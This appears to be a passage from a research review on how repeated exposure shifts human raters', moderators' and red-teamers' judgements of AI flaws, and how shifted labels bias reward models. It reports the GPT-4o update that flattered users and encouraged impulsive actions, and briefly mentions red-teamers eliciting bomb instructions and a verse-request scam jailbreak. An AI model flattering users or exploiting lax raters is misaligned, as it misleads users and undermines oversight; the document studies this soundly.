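In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated how accurate the headlines were when they first saw them, instead of how interesting they were. This protected them from the effect for false headlines, reducing it by 0.15 points on a six-point scale, although the estimate was imprecise (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28). Annotators who check facts may already have this protection, while those who compare the tone of two answers may not. The effect should also matter more for a myth that a model keeps repeating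 than for invented citations, which are new each time.

Evidence that exposure changes what people count as harmful is weaker. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who said they had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a comment toxic, while those who had been its target had 48% higher odds. If someone with neither experience would call half of a set of comments toxic, these figures imply about 44% for witnesses and 60% for targets. One explanation suggested in the paper is that witnesses compare new comments with worse ones they remember. But participants were not assigned to see abuse, and those who have seen a lot of it probably also differ from others in age and in where they spend time online. Participants also answered the questions about their experience after labelling, so the comments may have influenced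 their answers.

*HateBuffer* (2025), which proposes software to soften hateful posts before moderators read them, warns that repeated exposure may numb moderators or make them more sensitive. The dual-process theory of habituation allows for both. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same moderators over time, and *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that such studies are scarce.

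Asking moderators whether they have changed is a poor substitute for checking their labels over time. One of the two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* felt that antithesis grew more annoying the more of it they read. Yet that annotator's labels barely changed in one set of examples, with about 17% marked as annoying in the first half and 18% in the second. These examples were harmless, unlike much of the material moderators review.

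### Strain

Much of the research on moderators concerns their health. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and 19 in the United States. In both groups, about 26% scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For depression, the figures were 49% for the international group and 42% for the American group. In clinical interviews, only one of the 19 American moderators met the criteria for a current PTSD diagnosis.

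The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not reliably predict their symptoms. But most spent about four hours or less, so the study could not show the effect of a full day of exposure. It also had no measurements from before the moderators started the job.

People who label AI output report strain too. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), annotators judged whether text from language models was toxic, and the researchers repeatedly asked how the work affected them. In their most negative answer, 30% of annotators said the work harmed their well-being "much more" than similar work without toxic text, and another 32% said "a bit more".

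None of these figures shows that the moderators or annotators judged less well. A distressed person might skim past the worst material or flag anything that resembles it, but whether distress alters preference labels needs to be tested separately. The absence of distress doesn't prove that someone's judgement is sound, either. If the moral repetition effect works by weakening anger, the raters who have become most lenient may feel no distress.

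### Red-teamers and known issues

Red-teamers have received much less study than moderators. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams and that companies have little incentive to disclose what they do. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that moderators' experience is only a partial guide to that of red-teamers, who help to create the harmful material. For example, a red-teamer may write in the voice of a white supremacist to test whether the model will cooperate.

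Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, though participants in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. These reports of strain don't show whether a red-teamer who has coaxed bomb-making instructions out of a model fifty times still considers them as dangerous as on the first day. Measuring that would require the same red-teamers to rate the same outputs early and late in a project.

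Even a change in what red-teamers report would be hard to interpret, because they search for failures that nobody has recorded, while annotators judge whatever comes next in the queue. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the model will write a scam email if the request is in verse, and the team adds this to its list of known issues. Colleagues who run into the same failure will probably recognise it but not report it, since a duplicate report takes time and earns no credit.

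When red-teamers skip duplicates, the pattern of reports is almost the same as under habituation. Reports of the repeated failure dwindle while reports of new ones continue. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to show red-teamers an output and ask whether it contains the failure. Someone who is only skipping duplicates will say yes at once.

Red-teamers save effort by not logging a known failure again, as long as the failure stays the same. But if ten red-teamers each make 200 attempts a week, a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts will turn up about 20 times a week. If an update raises the rate to 5%, that becomes about 100 times, but the list of known failures will still have one entry for it. A quick tally of repeats would reveal the increase. An entry can also come to cover something much worse than its first example. A team that recorded "flatters the user" after the model gushed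 over a poem might use the same entry when the model praises someone for stopping their medication.

### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can come to accept a fault that everyone in it still notices. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed NASA's procedures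 and did not knowingly gamble with lives, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight carries the same risk p, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)^24, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. So 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk of one in nine. By the same standard, 1,000 conversations in which a model's known flaw hurt nobody are compatible with harm in up to 0.3% of conversations, or 3,000 per million.

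Unlike habituation, this doesn't depend on any one person's exposure. New employees learn from meetings and documents to accept the fault, so replacing tired staff may not help. The table shows how the explanations differ.

| Why a familiar fault goes unreported | If asked directly, an experienced tester | A newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Often misses it | Notices it |
| Moral repetition effect | Sees it but rates it as less serious than before | Rates it as more serious |
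| Known-issue triage | Sees it and rates it as seriously as ever | Reports it until told that it is on the list |
| Normalisation of deviance | Sees it and explains why it is acceptable | Objects until they learn the local standard |

### The GPT-4o update

None of the four explanations fits OpenAI's best-known failure to stop a flawed model. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

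OpenAI's automated tests, however, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem.

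Overruling the testers was not obviously careless at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often seem odd during development and that it's hard to trust a vague feeling against hundreds of other signals. The testers' feeling deserved less weight if they had often felt the same about updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI's account doesn't say how often that happened. The account also doesn't rule out that testers had grown used to milder flattery in earlier versions, which could explain why they sensed a change without naming it.

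OpenAI's launch resembles *Challenger* more closely in how the organisations treated unease that nobody could quantify. The night before the shuttle launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but they lacked the data that NASA's engineering culture required. OpenAI had used its tests for made-up content and deception more to track progress than to block a release. It has since called its launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases over such problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the numbers look good.

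## When repeated exposure makes AI flaws easier to spot

The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off may have noticed because they had used earlier versions so much. Radiologists report similar hunches, sensing at a glance that something is wrong with an image before they can say what. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, cite evidence that these hunches are right more often than chance, whereas untrained people's are not. If radiologists owe this ability to the thousands of images they have seen, seeing thousands of AI answers might make annotators better at catching recurring flaws, the opposite of what habituation would do.

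### How people learn to see a pattern

Perceptual learning is an improvement, through repeated practice, in the ability to tell stimuli apart. It often takes thousands of trials over days or weeks, according to *Feature-based attention enables robust, long-lasting location transfer in human perceptual learning*, and the gains can last for months or years. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* describes two explanations. Practice may sharpen the responses of cells in the visual system, or the cells may respond as before while the brain gives more weight to the informative ones. Either change would raise sensitivity (d′). The second is more plausible for readers of AI text, because noticing a stock phrase doesn't require sharper eyesight.

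Raat and colleagues trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions. After judging each mammogram, participants were told its category but not where to look. In tests before and after training, they saw 200 mammograms for half a second each. For 12 of the 15, sensitivity (d′) rose for every kind of abnormal mammogram, even those with no visible lesion. These showed either the healthy breast of a woman with cancer or a breast years before cancer appeared. Visible lesions remained the easiest to detect. Participants retained little of the improvement a week later, and Raat and colleagues note that radiologists' skill at a glance depends on how many cases they read each year, not on their years of experience. A long break, which should help a habituated rater, should therefore harm one who relies on a learned skill.

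Learning can extend to new examples. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices to pick which of two chest X-rays showed a tumour. The novices also improved on X-rays they had never seen. But in *Advances in perceptual learning*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that gains in simple visual tasks often disappear when the stimulus changes slightly. Likewise, learning to spot one model's recurring flaws may be of little use to an annotator working with the next model.

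People also learn more when they have a reason to look. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites experiments in which people learned from practice with attention but not from the same amount of practice without it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) summarises a small study in which women chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

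Feedback can also help people learn to spot AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to tell the two apart. Participants were randomly assigned either to learn the right answer after each pair or to get no feedback. People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time and people without it 55.4%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for people who got feedback, while the others did not improve.

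Participants who received no feedback were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that a person had written the easier one. Feedback weakened this assumption. Seventeen pairs is very little practice, but the result suggests that exposure without feedback can leave a mistaken assumption uncorrected.

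### Five readers and 300 articles

The best evidence that experience can make people very good at spotting AI-written text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 60 articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same titles. Four freelancers did not use language models for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They were practically guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models for writing tasks such as editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. The average rates imply a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and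 3.3 for the second.

The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60 articles, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The table shows each person's catch rate, with false alarms in brackets.

| Annotator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
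| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |

For the last batch, the researchers paid the annotators to list the clues they used and told o1-pro to avoid them. Four of the five still caught at least 87% of the articles. Annotator 3 had already failed on ordinary o1-pro articles after treating contractions and slang, which o1-pro used freely, as signs of a human writer. Annotator 2 relied heavily on words that AI overuses and did worst on Claude, a model this annotator had never used. Rules that people learn from one model can fail on another, and people may not find this out without feedback.

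The annotators mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced group suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came up in 36% of explanations, for example when an article kept listing things in threes. Other clues were overly perfect grammar (25%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same (22%).

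Even these annotators missed some very common patterns. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles, but only one of the five picked up on such names.

Russell and colleagues first found one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, who also did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study compares different people, so it can't prove that using language models made the five better. They may have been more careful readers to begin with. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing.

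The two results are compatible if the kind of use matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never study its prose. Someone who edits AI drafts has to read them closely and knows that a model wrote them, which is a form of feedback. Randomly assigning novices to edit AI drafts for a few weeks would test this explanation.

### Newer models

The 300-article study used models from 2024. Ramos reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are generally little better than chance at identifying AI output. Only two of the 24 results on text were reliably better than chance. But Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, not the number of judgements, so two raters who identified 97% and 99% of AI-written application statements didn't count as reliably better than chance. Many of the studies also tested subject experts, such as surgeons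 and lecturers, who may have had little practice with AI prose.

Newer models still leave recognisable marks in their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, identified 97% of AI-written texts while wrongly flagging only one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But both detectors were AI models, and people may not be able to notice the same marks.

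A small test in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* suggests that some experienced users cannot recognize AI writing, at least in short passages. Two researchers who use language models in their own writing judged three-sentence passages from research papers. They could not tell passages by GPT models, including GPT-6, from passages that people had written in 2019. Both had still learned to treat the phrase "rather than" as a sign of AI, which made them more suspicious of human writing that contained it. One suspected 41% of the 2019 passages with the phrase and 21% of those without it, and the other suspected 24% and 11%. Three sentences contain far fewer clues than a whole article, so this test doesn't contradict the earlier result.

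Readers outside the laboratory may make the same mistake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, does not establish whether reviewers who accuse a book of being AI-written have spotted real signs of AI writing.

### A phrase that annoys its readers

"Rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. GPT-6 used it about twice per 1,000 words when it wrote papers from real titles and abstracts. GPT-4o used it no more often than the 2019 papers did, so it seems to be a habit of some newer models. The phrase is strong evidence of AI writing in the literature as a whole, but weak evidence that a model wrote any particular sentence, because 36% of the 2019 papers also contain it and nobody knows how much of a given 2026 paper a model wrote.

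Two annotators judged whether 1,000 of these phrases were annoying, seeing them in random order and without knowing where they came from. The junior annotator, five years past a PhD, was annoyed by 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The senior annotator, 17 years past a PhD, was annoyed by 8.3% of the 2026 uses and none of the 2019 uses. The junior annotator marked 91 uses as annoying and the senior annotator marked 66, but they both marked only 19 of the same ones.

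Neither annotator clearly became more tolerant of the phrase. The table shows the share of uses they found annoying in each successive fifth of the work.

| Annotator | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 6% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Senior | 5% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

Of the 80 repeated items, the junior annotator gave 61 the same label and the senior annotator 67, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". But items were repeated within a batch, so this check could not detect changes between batches, and the senior annotator's standard seems to have changed between them. The share of 2026 uses that this annotator found annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each. The second batch contained more 2026 uses, which should have made the annotators more tolerant if they had behaved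 like the people who judged blue dots.

The junior annotator found the same share of 2026 uses annoying in both batches, but found four of the 2019 uses annoying in the second batch and none in the first. In a later set, this annotator was annoyed by 17.9% of 2026 uses. The paper says this fits growing sensitisation, the process that strengthens responses in the dual-process theory. The junior annotator also began to recognise finer patterns, such as contrasts between abstract near-opposites, which would fit perceptual learning. The paper cautions that once someone has noticed a pattern, it can seem more common than it is.

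This is weak evidence that exposure makes flaws easier to spot. Both annotators helped write the paper, expected the newer uses to annoy them more, and labelled the second batch after the first had been analysed. As reviewers, they had also seen the phrase often before the study. The paper proposes a better test, which would vary how many examples people read before the ones used in the analysis.

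People can also dislike a habit across many texts but favor it in a single answer. In two sets of human preference data, answers containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. That would raise an even chance of being chosen to about 58% or 55%. The answers may have differed in other ways, but raters who compare only two answers at a time can't object to a phrase for appearing in hundreds of others.

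### Surface habits and false claims

Raters already know that a model wrote the output, but skill at recognising AI writing should still help them notice surface habits, such as stock phrases, lists of three and compliments at the start of a reply. These habits recur in similar words, and raters can see them without looking anything up. Repeated exposure should make them easier to spot for raters who have a reason to look, though raters may still decide that they don't matter. Flattery such as praise for a weak business plan is harder to spot, because the rater has to judge the plan as well as the wording.

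Exposure does not necessarily help raters spot false claims in fluent prose. A wrong date looks like a right one, and a rater who never checks it gets no feedback. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important clue for their annotators. The annotators could therefore recognise AI articles almost perfectly without knowing whether the articles were accurate. Fluency may even make raters less likely to catch errors if they trust text that is easy to read, as the Czech participants tended to do.

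Raters can learn to recognize some fabricated details by their style. An expert called Emily becomes suspicious when the name turns up in a tenth article, and invented quotations may all sound alike. These patterns can disappear when the model changes. o1-pro tended to name real people, and a false statement about a real person can't be spotted this way. Raters who regularly look claims up could still learn which kinds tend to be false and check those first, but they would have to keep looking claims up.

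## Preference raters over time and the models trained on their labels

Exposure to a flaw, whether it dulls raters or sharpens them, affects a model only if it changes the choices they record. Raters do sometimes choose differently when they judge the same answers again, but a changed choice can have several causes. The rater may have had no firm opinion and picked almost at random both times. The rater's standard may have moved, which is drift. Drift counts as habituation only if it comes from meeting a particular flaw repeatedly. Suppose raters judge old pairs of answers a second time, and one answer in each pair has a flaw. The records should then differ according to the cause:

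| Cause | Choices that change the second time |
|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | About as many move towards the flawed answer as away from it |
| Drift | More move in one direction than in the other |
| Habituation | More move towards the flawed answer, mainly for flaws the rater has met often |

Most studies of preference raters have measured only how often choices change.

### How often raters contradict themselves

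Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings of AI answers don't reflect a real preference. They searched PRISM, a public collection of people's scores for chatbot answers, for cases where one person had scored answers to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the two answers differed in more than half of the 136 pairs, and different answers can deserve different scores.

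In 44 of the pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 once and 15 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real opinion to report in 25 of the 44 cases, and had apparently formed an opinion on the spot in another 14. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

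These 44 cases can't show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The analysis also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell over time. For example, one person gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same answer, in which the model had only repeated the user's words. The person may have grown more tolerant of this fault if the 1 came first. If the 47 came first, they may have learned to spot the fault or just read more carefully the second time.

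The same paper examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Among pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. People who were less consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so inconsistency did not cancel out across the group. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone became more lenient. Also, someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent whatever the wording.

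*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeated their preferences. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier questions, and the model had used personal information about them in only one of the answers. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

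Raters were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people used five-point scales to rate how similar two answers were overall, in meaning and in form. Each saw three of the pairs twice, with the answers' positions switched and at least 12 other items in between. On each scale, 16 to 19 of the 24 repeat ratings matched the first rating exactly, and the rest differed by one point. But the repeats came in the same round, so people may have remembered the pairs, and judging similarity depends less on taste than choosing a favorite does. Different people's ratings of the same pair were further apart, with overall ratings within one point of each other in only 78% of comparisons, so disagreement between raters is poor evidence that any one of them is unsteady.

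Random inconsistency can hide a sizeable drift. If a rater judges 100 pairs again and changes 32 choices, as in the three-day study, chance alone could easily move 21 of them towards the flawed answer and 11 away from it. A shift of ten percentage points in one rater's preferences could therefore be mistaken for noise. Pooling several raters would make such a shift easier to see, provided they shifted in the same direction.

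### Raters who miss swaps of their own choices

Raters' accounts of their choices can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 annotators choose the better of two AI answers and then explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval, 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 reported none. One annotator had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information".

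The swaps came after annotators had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that they would choose differently on another day. The page also showed only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with. Many of the original choices may have been close, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some probably noticed a swap and didn't report it, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. Even so, annotators who defend choices they never made can't reliably say whether they still agree with the labels they gave last month.

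### Time of day, tiredness and familiar websites

Much larger datasets exist for web search, where people rate pages so that engineers can compare versions of a search engine. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand such ratings from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The judges used a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Microsoft trained the judges, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

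Average scores varied by hour, from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it. They were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. in the judge's local time, and the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. Scores also varied by about two points over the week. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so rating one at night and the other at noon could decide which looks better.

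Many judges can also change how they label at the same time. In April 2021, a Bing quality measure that normally moved by about 0.1 points a day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Averaging over many judges did not remove the shift, which came mostly from judges in a few countries and disappeared when the team collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect the cause was a major religious festival, which would have changed the judges' routines, but they could not confirm this.

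Scores rose by about 1.1 points per hour of a session and became less varied, while each label took slightly less time than the one before. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. The mammogram readers in England similarly sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on. But tiredness can't be the only influence, because judges who worked through the night gave lower scores the longer they continued. The analysis of sessions didn't compare the scores with correct ones, so it can't separate lost sensitivity from a shift in criterion.

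In the finding closest to habituation, judges gave a page about half a point more for each time they had already seen its website, so a site's fifth appearance scored about two points higher than its first. The number of appearances was almost unrelated to time in the session, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Thomas and colleagues suggest the cause is the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more because they are familiar.

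Selection could produce the same pattern, because only sites that the search engine returns often can appear five times, and those may be better sites. The paper describes an adjustment for differences between judges but none for differences between sites. Judges may also have learned which sites were reliable. If mere exposure is the right explanation and also applies to AI models, an annotator who works with one model for weeks will score all its answers more generously, including those with flaws the annotator has never seen. Habituation would instead make the annotator more lenient mainly towards the repeated flaw.

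Some evidence suggests that judges' standards shift over longer periods. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of search judges who sometimes received a near-copy of a document they had already rated for the same topic. The judges gave the near-copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection. In some collections, a different label was more likely when more time had passed between the two copies. Drifting standards could explain that increase better than purely random inconsistency, which wouldn't grow with time, but the judges may also have forgotten the guidelines.

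### Growing tolerance over three rounds

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting habituation among people who judge AI answers. Three academics rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds, each in a different month. According to the study, they drifted towards accepting speculative content as good enough. In the last round, for instance, one question was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini answered that the charter did not exist, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three reported the problem. Throughout the study, the evaluators tended to reward long answers and plentiful references, even when the references were poor.

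This could be habituation, but the study can't establish it because the questions and the forms changed every time.

| Round | Questions | What the evaluators filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events | Scores from 1 to 5 on named criteria, with explanations |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems | Scores from 1 to 5 on reworded questions, with clarity and satisfaction added |
| 3 | 6 designed to mislead, about things that don't exist | Yes-or-no reports of errors, with descriptions |

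The misleading questions invited speculation, so the last round probably contained more speculative content for evaluators to let through. The change in rating format could also make evaluators look more tolerant even if their opinions stayed the same. Someone who would have given a speculative answer 3 out of 5 in the first round had to decide in the third whether to call it an error, and could have said no without thinking any better of the answer.

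Much smaller changes to a form can alter people's labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of one task, all with the same 3,000 tweets. The versions differed only in how they arranged the questions about hate speech and offensive language. The share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and models trained on the different sets of labels made different predictions.

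Two of these versions are also relevant to repeated exposure. In one, people checked a batch of tweets for hate speech and then checked the same tweets for offensive language. In the other, they did the reverse. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they checked for offensive language first and 54.4% when they checked for it second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. Familiarity could also explain the drop, since people had already seen every tweet.

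Other things also changed during the Aveiro study. The companies may have updated their chatbots between rounds. A copying mistake prevented any assessment of citations in the first round, so the greater attention to references in the second isn't evidence that the evaluators themselves changed. Evaluators also reported an overwhelming workload, so tiredness is a serious alternative explanation. Oliveira and colleagues varied the tasks partly because they expected repetitive work to dull the evaluators' judgement. This was a sensible precaution, but varying the tasks also removed the fixed standard needed to measure habituation.

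### Why public data rarely allow a test

Testing for habituation requires records of who gave each label, when they gave it, and how often they had already met the flaw. It also requires the same person to judge some answers twice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), researchers can usually obtain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. Records of what the rater saw earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks are usually missing. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets, the same person seldom judges an output twice.

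Researchers need work records and repeated items to rule out tiredness or a changed model as the reason raters penalise a flaw less over time. They also need rater IDs, because a fall in complaints about flattery could otherwise just mean that new people had joined the project. Most preference datasets record which answer people chose but not which flaws it had. Researchers could identify invented citations themselves by looking up every reference, then check whether each rater penalised false ones less over time. To identify flattery, they would need new raters, whose standards could have shifted too.

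Companies that employ annotators are much better placed to run the test because they can see each person's whole history. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that their prediction about rising exposure can't be tested by outsiders without such data.

### How a shared shift reaches the reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data from raters. They suspect that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that give immediate emotional comfort. Their mathematics applies to any shift that many raters share, including habituation to a flaw.

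Suppose an annotator compares a clean answer with one that contains an invented citation but is otherwise clearer and more persuasive. Let the appeal be the advantage of the flawed answer's other qualities, and let the penalty be how much the citation counts against it. The usual model of preferences then gives

P(clean preferred) = σ(penalty − appeal)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If the appeal is 0.8 and the penalty is 1.0, annotators choose the clean answer 55.0% of the time. If habituation reduces the penalty to 0.4, they choose it 40.1% of the time.

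When half of the labels come from fresh annotators and half from habituated ones, the clean answer wins 47.6% of the comparisons, and the reward model trained on this mixture scores the flawed answer about 0.10 higher than the clean one. In general, the average preference for the clean answer is p + fδ, where p is the fresh annotators' preference for it, f is the share of labels from habituated annotators, and δ is the change in their preference. Here δ is −14.9 percentage points, and the reward model starts to favor the flaw once f exceeds 34%, even though nearly two thirds of the labels still come from people who prefer the clean answer.

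The next stage of training can magnify a small difference in reward. During that stage, developers restrain the language model from moving too far from its starting point, with a strength λ. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a clean answer over a flawed one by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the clean answer's reward minus the flawed answer's. The table assumes that the model can give only these two answers and initially gives each half the time.

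| Labels from habituated annotators | Clean answer chosen | Reward gap | Flawed answers after training, λ = 1 | Flawed answers after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| A quarter | 51.3% | 0.05 | 49% | 38% |
| Half | 47.6% | −0.10 | 52% | 73% |
| All | 40.1% | −0.40 | 60% | 98% |

When training only weakly restrains the model, a shift in annotators' labels can do harm even before the reward model scores the flawed answer above the clean one. When a quarter of the labels come from habituated annotators, the clean answer still scores higher, but the trained model gives the flawed one three times as often as it would have with only fresh annotators. These figures are only illustrative, because real models choose among countless answers and training stops short of the ideal.

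Collecting more labels from the same mixture doesn't solve the problem. With 100 independent labels, the 95% confidence interval for the clean answer's share runs from about 38% to 57%, so a developer couldn't tell which answer annotators preferred. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 46.6% to 48.5%, and the developer can be confident that annotators prefer the flawed answer, even though fresh annotators would have chosen the clean one.

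Annotators who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar judgements, which reduces the information in their labels. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so their labels are only as informative as those of 48 independent people. This correlation widens the confidence interval but doesn't alter the average shift. Nobody has measured the correlation among annotators who do this work.

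### Random errors and shared shifts

Random errors do less damage than a shared shift because they can only pull a preference towards 50%. Reversing 30% of the fresh annotators' labels at random would lower the clean answer's share from 55% to about 52%. The flawed answer would win only if more than half of the labels were reversed.

Wu tested how well reward models withstand random errors by reversing some of the labels in a public dataset. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small reward model, while a larger one required about 33%. The usual accuracy test showed little of this damage, with accuracy falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed.

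The damage depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Habituation would also matter most in close comparisons. In the half-and-half example, the reward model's preference reverses only if the flawed answer's appeal lies between 0.7 and 1.0. Below 0.7, the model still prefers the clean answer, and above 1.0, even fresh annotators prefer the flawed one. If the flawed answer has no other advantage, annotators still choose the clean one 66% of the time. Flattery is therefore more worrying than a clumsy verbal tic, because many people find flattery appealing.

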